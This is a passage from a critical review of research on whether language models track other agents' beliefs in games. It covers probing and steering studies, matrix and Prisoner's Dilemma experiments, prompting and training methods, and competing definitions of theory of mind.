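A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that estimates one fact from these numbers, such as whether a character in a story holds a certain belief. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones. They keep the formula simple because a more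 powerful one might compute the answer itself instead of detecting one the model has already computed.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model runs. This makes the model's internal state look more like one that contains the belief. If the model relies on that information, its answer should change.

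*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) applied both methods to false-belief stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers gave Mistral-7B the story and a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They then used probes on the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. The probes could predict whether the statement was true from many heads. They couldn't predict Noor's belief from most heads, but they did so with over 80% accuracy from a few in the middle layers.

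Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral towards the state associated with "she believes this, but it is false". Its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while steering in random directions made no difference. The share of stories for which it got both versions right also rose, from 31% to 58%. The same method raised DeepSeek-7B's false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but its share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to treat characters as mistaken whether or not they were.

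*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives another reason to interpret steering carefully. The models read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." One part of the internal state held the colour, and another selected whose view to report. Replacing the colour changed the models' answers about reality roughly as strongly as their answers about Anna's belief. A researcher who asked only about Anna could have mistaken this general store of colours for a store of her beliefs.

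Language models' representations of other people's beliefs are also fragile. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Bortoletto and colleagues found that these representations become more reliable as models get larger, but still change with irrelevant details of wording.

### What a model detects and what it reports

Sobotka and colleagues used probes and steering to study strategic play in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Their matrix games are easier to interpret than their poker game and word game because the best action follows directly from the payoffs and the opponent's strategy.

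Sobotka and colleagues created 4,000 two-by-two games, used most of them to train and tune the probes, and kept 800 for testing. For each game, they drew the payoffs at random between 0 and 10 and gave the opponent a fixed probability of choosing A. The model read the payoffs and a history of up to 30 rounds, then had to answer with a single letter. Random strategies had generated both sides' moves in the history, so the model had not played those rounds itself.

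Sobotka and colleagues compared two estimates of the opponent's strategy. They used a probe to read an internal estimate from the model's activations just before it chose its action. They got a verbal estimate by asking the model to state the opponent's probabilities, again without any written reasoning. The internal estimates were usually closer to the opponent's actual strategy. For payoff tables without any history of play, they were also usually closer to the equilibrium strategy. The researchers conclude that models form more accurate beliefs than they report.

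This comparison favours the probe, though, because the probe was trained on thousands of games. Suppose an opponent has chosen A in both rounds so far. The observed frequency of A is 100%, but if every strategy was equally likely at the start, the chance that the opponent chooses A next is only 75%. A probe can learn to make this adjustment during training, but the model's prompt didn't explain how the researchers had drawn the strategies. The models sometimes answered with fractions such as 4/6, which suggests that they were reporting observed frequencies. A model could therefore do worse than its probe even if it reported the best estimate it had.

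The researchers also tested whether a similar formula could make the estimates from the raw history and payoffs, without a language model. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the probe may have read little more than a count of the opponent's moves. For the equilibrium, and for the opponent's type, which the next experiment tested, the formula did no better than chance, while the probe did clearly better. This is stronger evidence that the model had combined the information in some way.

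### Identifying the opponent's type

In another experiment, Sobotka and colleagues had the model infer which of two types its opponent was, and varied the number of steps the inference required.

- One step: the prompt gave each type's strategy. In the sample prompt, one type chooses A 28% of the time and the other 63%, so the model has to compare the history with two numbers.
- Two steps: each type had different strategies for "blue" and "red" rounds, so the model had to examine the two kinds of round separately before comparing.
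- Three steps: the prompt gave only a payoff table for each type. The model had to work out the equilibrium strategy for each table, then compare both with the history.

With one step, the probes identified the type more than 75% of the time in the larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. With two, accuracy fell below 65%, and with three it levelled off or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. The models' verbal answers also got worse. A more powerful probe showed the same decline, so the information had probably not just moved into a form that a simple probe could not read.

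The tasks differ in difficulty even for a perfect reasoner. With the numbers in the sample prompts and 15 rounds of history, it would identify the type about 92% of the time in the one-step task but only 78% in the three-step task, where the two equilibrium strategies choose A 51% and 70% of the time. The sample two-step task is the easiest, because one type chooses A in 82% of red rounds and the other in 5%. The drop from one step to two is therefore better evidence than the drop from two to three that models struggle to combine inferences.

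Results from newer models support this interpretation. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, did better with two steps than with one, apparently using the extra information from the two kinds of round. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, got worse with each added step.

Sobotka and colleagues also measured how often the open-weight models chose the best response to the opponent's true type. The rate fell from one step to two, then rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen at three steps, even though the type was hardest to read from the models' activations at that point. The researchers suggest that the models responded directly to the history and payoffs without identifying the type.

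A simpler explanation may be that neither action was better than the other. The three-step games were zero-sum, and both actions earn the same on average against an opponent who plays a mixed equilibrium strategy. Against the first type in the sample prompt, for example, A and B both earn about 6.4 points. If the opponents played these strategies, either action was a best response, and the reported rates depend on how the software handled ties.

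### Updating a belief after each round

A player should also revise its belief by the right amount after each new move. Bayes' rule gives this amount. Let *b*ₜ(1) and *b*ₜ(2) be the model's probabilities for the two types after round *t*, and let π₁(*a*) and π₂(*a*) be the probabilities that each type chooses the action *a* just observed. Then

observed update = log(*b*ₜ(1)/*b*ₜ(2)) − log(*b*ₜ₋₁(1)/*b*ₜ₋₁(2))

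expected update = log(π₁(*a*)/π₂(*a*))

Suppose the model starts at 50% for each type in the one-step example, and the opponent chooses A. The first type is 0.28/0.63 = 0.44 times as likely as the second to choose A, so its odds should fall from 1 to 0.44 and its probability from 50% to 31%. The expected update is log(0.44), or −0.81. If the model lowers the probability only to 40%, its observed update is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, half the expected size.

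The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between observed and expected updates across many games, calculated separately for each round. A model that always moved its belief half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of observed updates against expected ones, which would be 0.5 for that model.

In the early rounds, Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount. By round 10, the coefficient for internal beliefs in the matrix games had dropped to less than half its starting value, and Llama's slope was below 1, a sign that it was reacting too little to new moves. Its verbal beliefs started out less coherent than its internal ones, and their coherence also declined. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were tested only on verbal beliefs, whose coherence declined more slowly than Llama's.

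Some of the decline in the coherence of internal beliefs may come from how the coefficient works. In later rounds, a good belief is often close to 0% or 100%, where small errors have large effects on the logarithm. A probe that reads 97% when it should read 95% adds an error of 0.53, about two thirds the size of the update in the example. The same two-point error at 50% adds only 0.08. A probe with constant accuracy could therefore make beliefs look less coherent as the game goes on.

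### Acting on the belief

To study the belief-action gap, Sobotka and colleagues compared each model's expected payoff with the payoff from best-responding to its own decoded belief. The best response would have given a higher payoff in about 95% of 1,000 games.

The comparison used the probabilities that a model gave to A and B, so a model that gave the better action 99% still counted as having room to improve. The 95% figure is therefore not how often the models chose the wrong action. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama closed only 34.4% of the distance between choosing at random and playing optimally, which is like giving the better action a probability of about 67% when games are weighted by their stakes. The decoded belief was good enough to recover 96.2% of the remaining distance.

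Most of Llama's loss must have a cause other than failing to use what it knew about the opponent, which is the problem the name "belief-action gap" suggests. With payoffs and strategies drawn as in this experiment, a level-1 player, who ignores the history and treats the opponent as a coin toss, would close about 87% of the distance from random to optimal play. Knowing the opponent's habits adds only the remaining 13%. Llama closed just 34.4%, so it must often have failed to compare its own payoffs properly. Similarly, Riemer and colleagues found that Llama 3 often missed the best response even when the prompt gave the opponent's next move.

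The prompt allowed only a one-letter answer, which made this comparison harder because the models had to do the arithmetic without writing anything down. A person could do it on paper in under a minute.

Llama also had a bias towards the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response to its decoded belief, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. Reversing the order of the actions showed that the bias followed the letter, not the position. GPT-5.4 mini favoured B instead, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no letter bias. Such a bias lowers a model's payoff no matter how well the model understands its opponent.

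To test whether the decoded beliefs affected the models' actions, Sobotka and colleagues steered the models towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy and checked whether the action probabilities moved closer to those the model gave when the opponent really had that strategy. They did in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the beliefs seem to influence the choice, but not very much. This is partly because a new belief about the opponent should not change the choice in the half of random tables that have a dominant action.

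Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more than leaving it in the activations, and it reduced Llama's letter bias. But it did not reliably raise payoffs, which is consistent with the models also being bad at combining a belief with the payoff table.

### Is decodable information a belief?

One objection to these results is that a probe finds the formula that best predicts the truth, which may not be the information the model acts on. The model might use a richer representation that the probe only partly captures. Steering with the probe's weights would then have a weak effect even if the model acted consistently on its own belief.

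Sobotka and colleagues reply that this would only explain how the gap arises. Later layers can easily read the information, and the model still plays worse than the information allows. They also found that the information was still readable in the late layers where the model settles on its action. The reply works for the payoffs, which do not depend on how the model stores its beliefs, but it does not establish that the model had an accurate belief in any fuller sense and ignored it.

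*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) shows more directly that a model may contain information without using it much. The researchers gave four open-weight models single rounds of all 144 two-by-two games covered by TMGBench. They looked for a signal of how strongly a model's own payoffs favoured an action against an opponent who chooses at random.

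Two of the models were versions of Qwen2.5, one before and one after training to follow instructions. Both contained this signal to a similar degree, and they made the same choice in 555 of 576 presentations. In the instruction-trained version, a stronger signal went with a higher chance of choosing the action that game theory recommends, even after Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea allowed for the actual payoffs. The earlier version showed no such link. Artificially strengthening the signal still shifted the earlier version's preferences in all nine of the games tested where both players have a dominant action, so the signal could affect its choices but normally had little influence on them.

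Probes detected the model's own incentive in all four models, with scores from 0.77 to 0.92 where 0.5 is chance, but did not detect the opponent's incentive in any of them. In a one-shot game, the opponent's payoffs are the only evidence about what the opponent will do. The reasoning might therefore break down before the model forms a belief about the opponent. That would also fit the choices of the three non-reasoning models, which played roughly like level-1 players, as did the people in the comparison data.

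But the fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, is a reason not to infer too much from a failed probe. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it almost always chose the recommended action, even in games where a player has to anticipate the opponent's dominant action. Its reasoning had presumably taken the opponent's payoffs into account. Ferraz and colleagues recorded its activations after it had already reached its decision, and the probe did not find the information that had probably led to that decision.

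### When the words on the actions decide

The names of the actions can matter even more than Llama's bias towards A suggests. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), models played 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves. When answering without reasoning, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round. Leaving out the game's name and rescaling the payoffs changed little, but renaming "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square" reduced their cooperation rates to between 36% and 52%.

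In the smaller Llama-3-8B, a probe identified with perfect accuracy whether the opponent had been cooperating or defecting, which was easy because each history contained only one of the two moves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then estimated what the model would have answered if it had stopped after each layer. Defection was the more likely answer for about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then jumped to 95% near the end, before the final layer reduced it to 39%. The late jump disappeared when the moves were labeled "Circle" and "Square".

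They conclude that the words trigger a cooperative response that overrides an ability to find the equilibrium. The evidence that the words trigger cooperation is good, but it is doubtful that they override an ability, because the models showed little of it when the words were removed. In 48 random games with neutral labels, the best of the four models came close to an equilibrium in 42% of games, and Llama-3-70B in none.

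### Following the reasoning sentence by sentence

All the open-weight models in Sobotka and colleagues' main tests had to answer immediately. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* follows a model that can reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, through 250 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the prompt showed the payoffs and the last ten rounds. The opponent followed one of five fixed strategies, such as grim trigger, which cooperates until the model defects and then defects in every remaining round.

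The researchers measured the model's belief by interrupting its reasoning rather than using a trained probe. After each sentence, they asked which of the five strategies the opponent was following and whether the model would cooperate or defect, and recorded the probability of each answer. The table shows how the answers changed between the start and the end of the reasoning.

| Opponent | Identified correctly: before, after | Probability of the best action: before, after |
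|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% |
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% |
| Chooses at random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% |

The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its decision did. In a typical round, the belief reached its final value 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent who always defected, and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. The decision typically settled 98% of the way through. Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the decision better than the reverse. In one round against an opponent who always cooperated, the model wrote that the opponent had cooperated regardless of the model's own moves, and within about five sentences it switched to defecting.

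We would expect this order if the belief guides the action, but the prompt also encouraged it by instructing the model to think about what the opponent was likely to do and which action would serve its own long-run interest. A model that followed this instruction would discuss the opponent first even if it had other reasons for its choice. The written reasoning did have some effect, since removing individual sentences from it changed what the model predicted later.

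The model often played well without identifying its opponent. Defecting is best against any opponent whose behaviour does not depend on the model's choices, and against grim trigger after a first defection. The model tended to defect when unsure, which explains how it could choose well against random opponents while identifying only 26% of them.

Tit-for-tat was the exception, because there the habit did harm. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had favoured the right one earlier. This percentage is less striking than it sounds, because the model already favoured tit-for-tat about half the time before it began to reason. It sometimes abandoned a correct belief after rechecking old rounds and finding one that seemed not to fit.

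Some of the wrong identifications were also reasonable. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the history looks the same whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or constant defection. The model's defections had kept it from seeing the evidence it needed. It could have obtained that evidence by cooperating once and checking whether the opponent cooperated in the next round.

These results qualify the claim that there is a belief-action gap. When this model could reason in writing, its actions mostly followed from its beliefs, and its most damaging failure came from misidentifying the opponent. But the results come from one fairly small model playing one game. They also cover only the beliefs the model states when asked, like the verbal beliefs in Sobotka and colleagues' study. The model's activations might still have contained the right answer after its written reasoning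 had rejected it.

The researchers also examined the activations with a method that estimates which words a model is inclined to produce later. In one round against tit-for-tat, the method detected "exploit" 605 tokens before the model wrote it. In about 74% of rounds, words about exploitation were among the top 20 candidates at some point but never appeared in the written reasoning. With 20 candidates at every token of a long text, some relevant words would probably turn up anyway. The researchers did not test whether removing these concepts changed the model's decision, so it is unclear whether the concepts influenced it.

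For stronger reasoning models, the evidence is limited to their stated beliefs and actions, because their developers do not publish the weights. In almost all of Sobotka and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated much more accurate beliefs than models that answered immediately. Claude's written reasoning included its estimate of the opponent's strategy, so the estimate was available when it chose an action. But the researchers compared payoffs with best responses only for GPT-5.4 mini, so they did not measure how much payoff GPT-5 or Claude still lost in going from belief to action.

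## Do prompting and training teach models to track an opponent, or only to play better?

Researchers have tried to improve models' play with longer prompting procedures, programs built around a model, and further training, and they usually report higher scores. But a score can rise either because the model estimates its opponent better or because it drops a bad habit, such as always choosing the same action, so it matters what each study measured.

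### K-Level Reasoning

Social chain-of-thought asks a model for one prediction before it chooses. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, extended this to any number of steps. At level 1, the model simply chooses a move. At level 2, the procedure is:

1. Open a new session of the model for each opponent, show it that opponent's past moves, and ask what it would do in that opponent's place.
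2. Put the simulated moves into the player's own prompt as predictions.
3. Ask for the player's best move given those predictions.

At level 3, each simulated opponent first runs the level-2 procedure, so it predicts what everyone else will do, including the player. With four opponents, a level-2 decision takes five model calls and a level-3 decision takes 21.

Zhang and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4, in a ten-round game where five players each try to guess 0.8 times the group's average. One player used one prompting method and the other four used another. The level-2 procedure won 65% of rounds on average across the opponents' methods, compared with 40% for a prompt that asked for a prediction first and 16% for an ordinary prompt. It also predicted the group's average more accurately than the prediction prompt did, from the first round onwards. The level-2 procedure used about 125,000 tokens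 per game, compared with 15,000 for the ordinary prompt. The extra text alone does not explain the gain, because a method in which GPT-4 repeatedly revised its own answer used even more tokens and won 37% of rounds.

The opponents were also GPT-4, so the procedure predicted GPT-4 by running GPT-4. Simple programs are a harder test of whether the procedure can model a different kind of player. Against programs that repeated the previous round's target number, the level-2 procedure won 75% of rounds and the ordinary prompt won 1%. When Zhang and colleagues added a little randomness to the programs' numbers (a standard deviation of about 2), the procedure won only 18%, no more than several simpler prompts did. A player who expected the programs to stay near the last target could still have won most of the early rounds.

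Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many steps of reasoning GPT-4's first guesses reflected. The estimate was 0.25 with the ordinary prompt, 1.18 at level 2 and 1.89 at level 3, close to the 1.91 they calculated for newspaper readers in an earlier experiment. Level 2 adds one round of simulation and level 3 adds two, so the estimates nearly match the number of steps the researchers' program supplied. Zhang and colleagues take the results as a strong sign that the procedure gives the model higher-order beliefs, but the results show only that GPT-4 could carry out each step when a program arranged them, not that it would reason as deeply by itself.

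More steps did not always help. Level 3 won slightly less often than level 2 against opponents with the ordinary prompt (77% versus 82%), but more often against level-2 opponents (60% versus 52%). The procedure has no step for deciding how deeply the opponent reasons. In Sohail and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment, GPT-5 apparently adjusted to its opponent's level without any such procedure.

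### Agents that test their guesses

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that does try to work out what kind of opponent it faces. It uses GPT-4 to write hypotheses in ordinary language, such as "this player always plays rock", and to predict the opponent's next move from each one. A separate program keeps a value *V* for every hypothesis and updates it after each prediction:

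new *V* = *V* + 0.3 × (result − *V*)

The result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. If *V* starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. Once *V* reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. A single wrong prediction ends this, because it lowers even the maximum value of 1 to 0.4. GPT-4 then sees the best earlier hypotheses and writes new ones.

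In the main test, two players walk around a map, collect objects that stand for rock, paper or scissors, and then duel. Against an opponent who always played rock, the agent averaged 50.5 points per episode, and the next best agent averaged 17.9. A harder opponent always played the move that would have beaten the agent's last one, a rule that Riemer and colleagues' models failed to exploit. Against this opponent, the agent averaged 23.2, and a simpler GPT-4 agent that planned ahead without testing hypotheses averaged 21.1. With only five episodes each and standard errors of about 5, this difference is too small to be meaningful. Versions of the agent with some parts removed did worse against the same opponent, which is better evidence that testing hypotheses helped.

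Cross and colleagues mainly measured points, which also depend on other skills. In a Prisoner's Dilemma on a similar map, an older reinforcement-learning agent without a language model outscored their agent against eight of ten kinds of opponent. They suggest that the older agent was better at collecting objects, since theirs often walked across the map for something it could have picked up nearby. Rewards in the rock-paper-scissors game are more direct evidence of tracking. They were negative or near zero before a hypothesis reached the threshold and high afterwards. But the program stores the hypotheses and their scores, so this is evidence about the whole system, not GPT-4 alone.

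Later designs also put part of the work outside the model. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the model build a diagram of how the opponent gets from what it observes, through possible beliefs, to an action. After every move, the model suggests what the opponent may have been thinking, and the system keeps the explanations that recur most often. *SAGE* (2026) more simply gives the model one summary of the opponent's whole history and another of its recent moves. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a study of repeated negotiation, the model role-plays the opponent based on the opponent's average past behaviour. This effectively assumes that the opponent doesn't change, which is a poor assumption if the opponent is learning.

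### Training through games

Another approach is to train the model itself. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B by having it play against or alongside itself in tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Training raised the model's scores by up to 28.7% in three harder games it had not practised, and also helped when several copies worked together on mathematics and science questions.

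None of these scores measures how well the model predicts another player. In the competitive games, Yuan and colleagues tested the model against a search program or an equilibrium strategy. Their evidence that it learned to recognise intentions is a few selected examples from its written reasoning, such as "Maybe they want me to play this card" after a teammate's hint in Hanabi. These examples cannot establish how often the model reasons this way or whether its guesses are right.

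Yuan and colleagues also trained models against a fixed expert opponent. The tic-tac-toe model did better at tic-tac-toe than the one trained by self-play, but worse at Connect Four. The poker model scored zero in all five other games. Yuan and colleagues call this a strategy collapse, but zeros in such different games might also mean the model had stopped producing valid moves. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that self-play has a similar weakness, because a model can learn to win with rules such as "King beats Queen" that are useless in other games.

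*GIFT* trained models on nine classic matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, and Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on matrix games rose from 40% to 64%. Success meant choosing an action that belongs to a Nash equilibrium, so, as with Nie and colleagues' training on random tables, a model gains nothing by noticing that its opponent plays badly. Training on tic-tac-toe alone raised the same score to 57%, so much of the gain may have come from general improvements, such as following the rules of a game more carefully. *GIFT* also multiplied all the payoffs in some training tables by −1 and describes this as preserving the equilibria. That is true only if the prompt also presents the numbers as losses, since otherwise every preference is reversed.

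Researchers who train models on theory-of-mind stories disagree about whether the skill carries over to new tasks. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) found that it doesn't in small models. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning does produce skills that carry over, provided the training stories can't be solved with shortcuts. Games have shortcuts too, so a study of whether training improves opponent modelling needs a way to detect them.

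### An opponent whose beliefs are known

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used opponents whose beliefs they could look up. The game is hide and seek with two hiding places, as in Devaine and colleagues' experiment. In each round the winner gains a point and the loser loses one. A match lasts 50 rounds, so scores run from −50 to 50, and a player who chooses by coin toss averages zero against any opponent.

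Three of the six main opponents were the *k*-ToM programs 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM. The other three, which did not model the player, were a biased random chooser, a reinforcement learner, and a win-stay/lose-shift program, which repeated its choice after a win and switched after a loss.

For the *k*-ToM programs, the software records two probabilities before every round: how likely the program is to choose each place, and its estimate of how likely the player is to choose each place. This let Xie and colleagues score three things separately.

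- **Payoff** is the number of points the model wins.
- **The action forecast** is the model's estimate of what the opponent will do, a first-order belief.
- **The belief report** is the model's estimate of what the opponent expects the model to do, a second-order belief.

Payoff is a poor measure of how well a player forecasts its opponent's moves or models its beliefs. Suppose a hider will choose left with probability 0.9. A seeker who forecasts 0.55 and one who forecasts 0.95 both look left and win equally often, although the first forecast is much worse. If the true probability is 0.52, a seeker who forecasts 0.48 is almost exactly right but still chooses the less likely side. A player can also forecast well without modeling what the opponent believes, for instance by noticing that it switches after every loss.

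Xie and colleagues scored forecasts and belief reports by mean squared error, the average squared difference from the recorded probability. For example, a forecast of 0.55 when the recorded probability is 0.9 has a squared error of 0.1225. They compared each result with the error from always guessing 0.5, which is often hard to beat because the recorded probabilities tend to be fairly close to 0.5. Most forecast tests used fixed histories, so every model saw the same evidence and its answers did not affect what happened next.

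### Prompts and training that improved play

In live matches, Xie and colleagues compared a prompt that asked only for a move with a structured prompt that first asked for the opponent's strategy, its next action and the best reply. Against 2-ToM, the structured prompt raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points per match (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1). Its score as seeker rose by 1.7 points, which could be chance. GPT-5.4 played these matches with reasoning switched off, so the structured prompt may have helped partly by letting it work out a move in writing.

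The same kind of prompt lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score against win-stay/lose-shift by 26.8 points when it played seeker and 31.9 when it played hider. Some hider prompts wrongly referred to the opponent's "hiding action", but this error could not have caused the drop as seeker. The runs also differed in other settings, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

One possible explanation is that a player can beat the win-stay/lose-shift rule in every round after the first by alternating sides, without looking at the opponent's moves. If a seeker looks left and finds the hider there, the hider has lost and moves right. If the seeker looks left and misses, the hider has won on the right and stays there. Either way, the seeker should look right next. By the same reasoning, a hider should switch sides every round. Qwen2.5-72B, with the prompt that asked only for a move, scored exactly 48 in each of 20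 matches against this opponent, which is what alternating would give after a loss in the first round. Qwen2.5-32B may also have happened to alternate until the structured prompt disrupted the habit.

Structured answers also did not guarantee that a model used its own prediction. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B's final action always matched the action it had called best. But that action was the right reply to its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker, compared with 959 of 1,000 as hider. The model seems to have preferred avoiding the predicted place in both roles, which is correct only for a hider.

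Xie and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. In fine-tuning, the model learned from 9,600 examples labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for predicting the opponent's move correctly and replying well. The table gives average points per match, first as seeker and then as hider.

| Opponent | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
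|---|---|---|---|
| 2-ToM | −13.5, −14.4 | +2.3, −1.2 | +1.0, +0.5 |
| Win-stay/lose-shift | – | – | +38.3, +33.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | +1.9, −14.7 | −8.6, −17.5 |

Fine-tuning raised the model's score against 2-ToM by about 15 points, but only to roughly what it would earn by tossing a coin. The model was no longer easy to exploit, but there is little sign that it had begun to exploit 2-ToM. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek also made most of their gains in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game by becoming harder to exploit.

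The large wins over win-stay/lose-shift after reinforcement learning are no better evidence of tracking, because a model that had mostly learned to alternate would also win by large margins. GPT-5.4 would easily notice and exploit such a habit, which would fit the losses in the last row. Xie and colleagues did not test the model in the same way just before reinforcement learning, so the table can't show how much of its play in the last column came from that training.

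### Learning to forecast

Xie and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model's better play came with better beliefs by giving six fixed ten-round histories to a version trained on structured answers. Its action forecasts had an error of 0.131, lower than the untrained model's 0.168 but much higher than the 0.052 from always guessing 0.5. Its belief reports had an error of 0.016, also worse than the 0.011 from a constant guess.

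They therefore trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B directly on the opponent's action probabilities. The prompt included the opponent's type and settings and the history of play. On 60 new matches, training cut the forecast error from 0.081 to 0.010, while a constant guess had an error of 0.059. This means the typical forecast was off by about 10 percentage points, down from about 28.

Writing out more of the opponent's internal state did not help. In another version, the model also had to report every number the opponent program stores (2 for 0-ToM, 13 for 1-ToM and 37 for 2-ToM). Its forecast error was 0.098, worse than a constant guess, even though its training included the true numbers. The comparison is unequal because the answers were longer and the training differed, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more detailed opponent model gives better predictions.

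When Xie and colleagues removed the opponent's type and settings from the prompt, the trained model's error on new matches rose from 0.012 to 0.052. The settings had stayed the same throughout training, so the main information missing from the prompt was which of three programs the model faced. The unfamiliar prompt may also have caused part of the rise, since the training prompts had always included the type and settings.

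To reduce that problem, they continued training two copies on the same examples. One copy always saw the opponent's type and settings, and the other saw them only half the time. When tested without this information, the first copy had an error of 0.049 and the second 0.034, so mixed training closed about two fifths of the gap between forecasting with the information and without it. Forecasts of 1-ToM and 2-ToM improved, but forecasts of 0-ToM got worse. Against 2-ToM, the second copy was still not reliably better than a constant guess. Some of the remaining gap is probably unavoidable, because even a perfect reasoner can't always identify an opponent within ten rounds.

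A different reinforcement-learning run rewarded the model for accurate probability forecasts and for choosing actions that followed from them. The model learned to act on its forecasts, and each part of its answer agreed with the next more than 99% of the time. But in new matches its forecasts were less accurate than a constant guess, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078, and it lost an average of 4.4 points per match.

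### Using a belief and inferring one

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, so Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 related tests on fixed histories, and this time let it reason. In the first test, the prompt gave the opponent program's exact rules, and GPT-5.4 had to update the program's state after each round, starting from its own previous answer. In six matches, 52 of 54 forecasts after the first round were within 0.001 of the correct value. The other two were missing because one answer broke off. GPT-5.4 could evidently do the calculations for opponents up to 2-ToM when given their rules.

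The next test withheld the rules and the opponent's identity. In 24 matches, GPT-5.4's forecast error was 0.064 when it reported only a forecast and 0.059 when it first reported what the opponent believed, a difference well within chance. Its belief reports had an error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 from always guessing 0.5. The reports may still have contained information, because a model that gets the direction right but is too confident can also do worse than a constant guess.

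Xie and colleagues then compared GPT-5.4's choices when it was given the opponent's true belief with its choices when given its own earlier report of that belief. For example, if the hider thinks GPT-5.4 is 60% likely to look left, the hider will probably choose the right, so GPT-5.4 should look right. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) with its own reports and in 52 (96.3%) with the true beliefs. Its forecast error also fell from 0.043 to 0.015. Beliefs taken from other matches led to much worse choices than the true ones, so GPT-5.4 was responding to the content of the belief, not just its presence in the prompt.

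Llama 3 had gained almost nothing in Battle of the Sexes from reading its opponent's actual next move, so GPT-5.4 was clearly much better at using such information. But once GPT-5.4 has the true belief, it only has to predict the opponent's move and choose a reply, which are two short steps. Working out the belief from past play is harder, and GPT-5.4 fell short at that.

These samples are small, with the 54 decisions coming from only six matches, one for each combination of role and *k*-ToM level. The gain from true beliefs is large enough to see even so, but six matches are too few to answer finer questions. In one such pilot, Xie and colleagues found no consistent benefit from asking for more deeply nested beliefs or from letting GPT-5.4 see its earlier reports.

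A lack of evidence in the histories does not fully explain GPT-5.4's errors without the rules. On the same 24 matches, a predictor that Xie and colleagues had trained on other matches with the same kinds of opponent had a forecast error of 0.019, about a third of GPT-5.4's. But the predictor had learned in training how these programs tend to behave, whereas GPT-5.4 had to work this out from at most nine rounds of play.

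## Does success or failure in these games show whether a model has a theory of mind?

The predictor that Xie and colleagues trained forecast its opponents' moves more accurately than GPT-5.4 did. Few people would conclude that it had a better theory of mind, since it had only learned how a few programs tend to behave. But forecasting what others will do is much of what a theory of mind is for, so anyone who denies that the predictor has one needs a reason. Researchers disagree about whether a good reason exists, largely because they define theory of mind differently.

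### Two definitions

One kind of definition looks only at what an agent achieves. Riemer and colleagues define functional theory of mind this way. A simple argument for it runs:

1. A theory of mind is the ability to predict other agents and respond well to them.
2. An agent has an ability if it does well across the situations that call for it, however it manages this.
3. So a model that adapts well to many different opponents has a theory of mind.

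Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take the word "theory" more literally. Their view leads to a different argument:

1. A theory of mind is a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions.
2. Someone with such a model applies it to all kinds of subjects. They also use it in both directions, to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions.
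3. A player can do well in a game without such a model.
4. So doing well in a game does not show that a player has a theory of mind.

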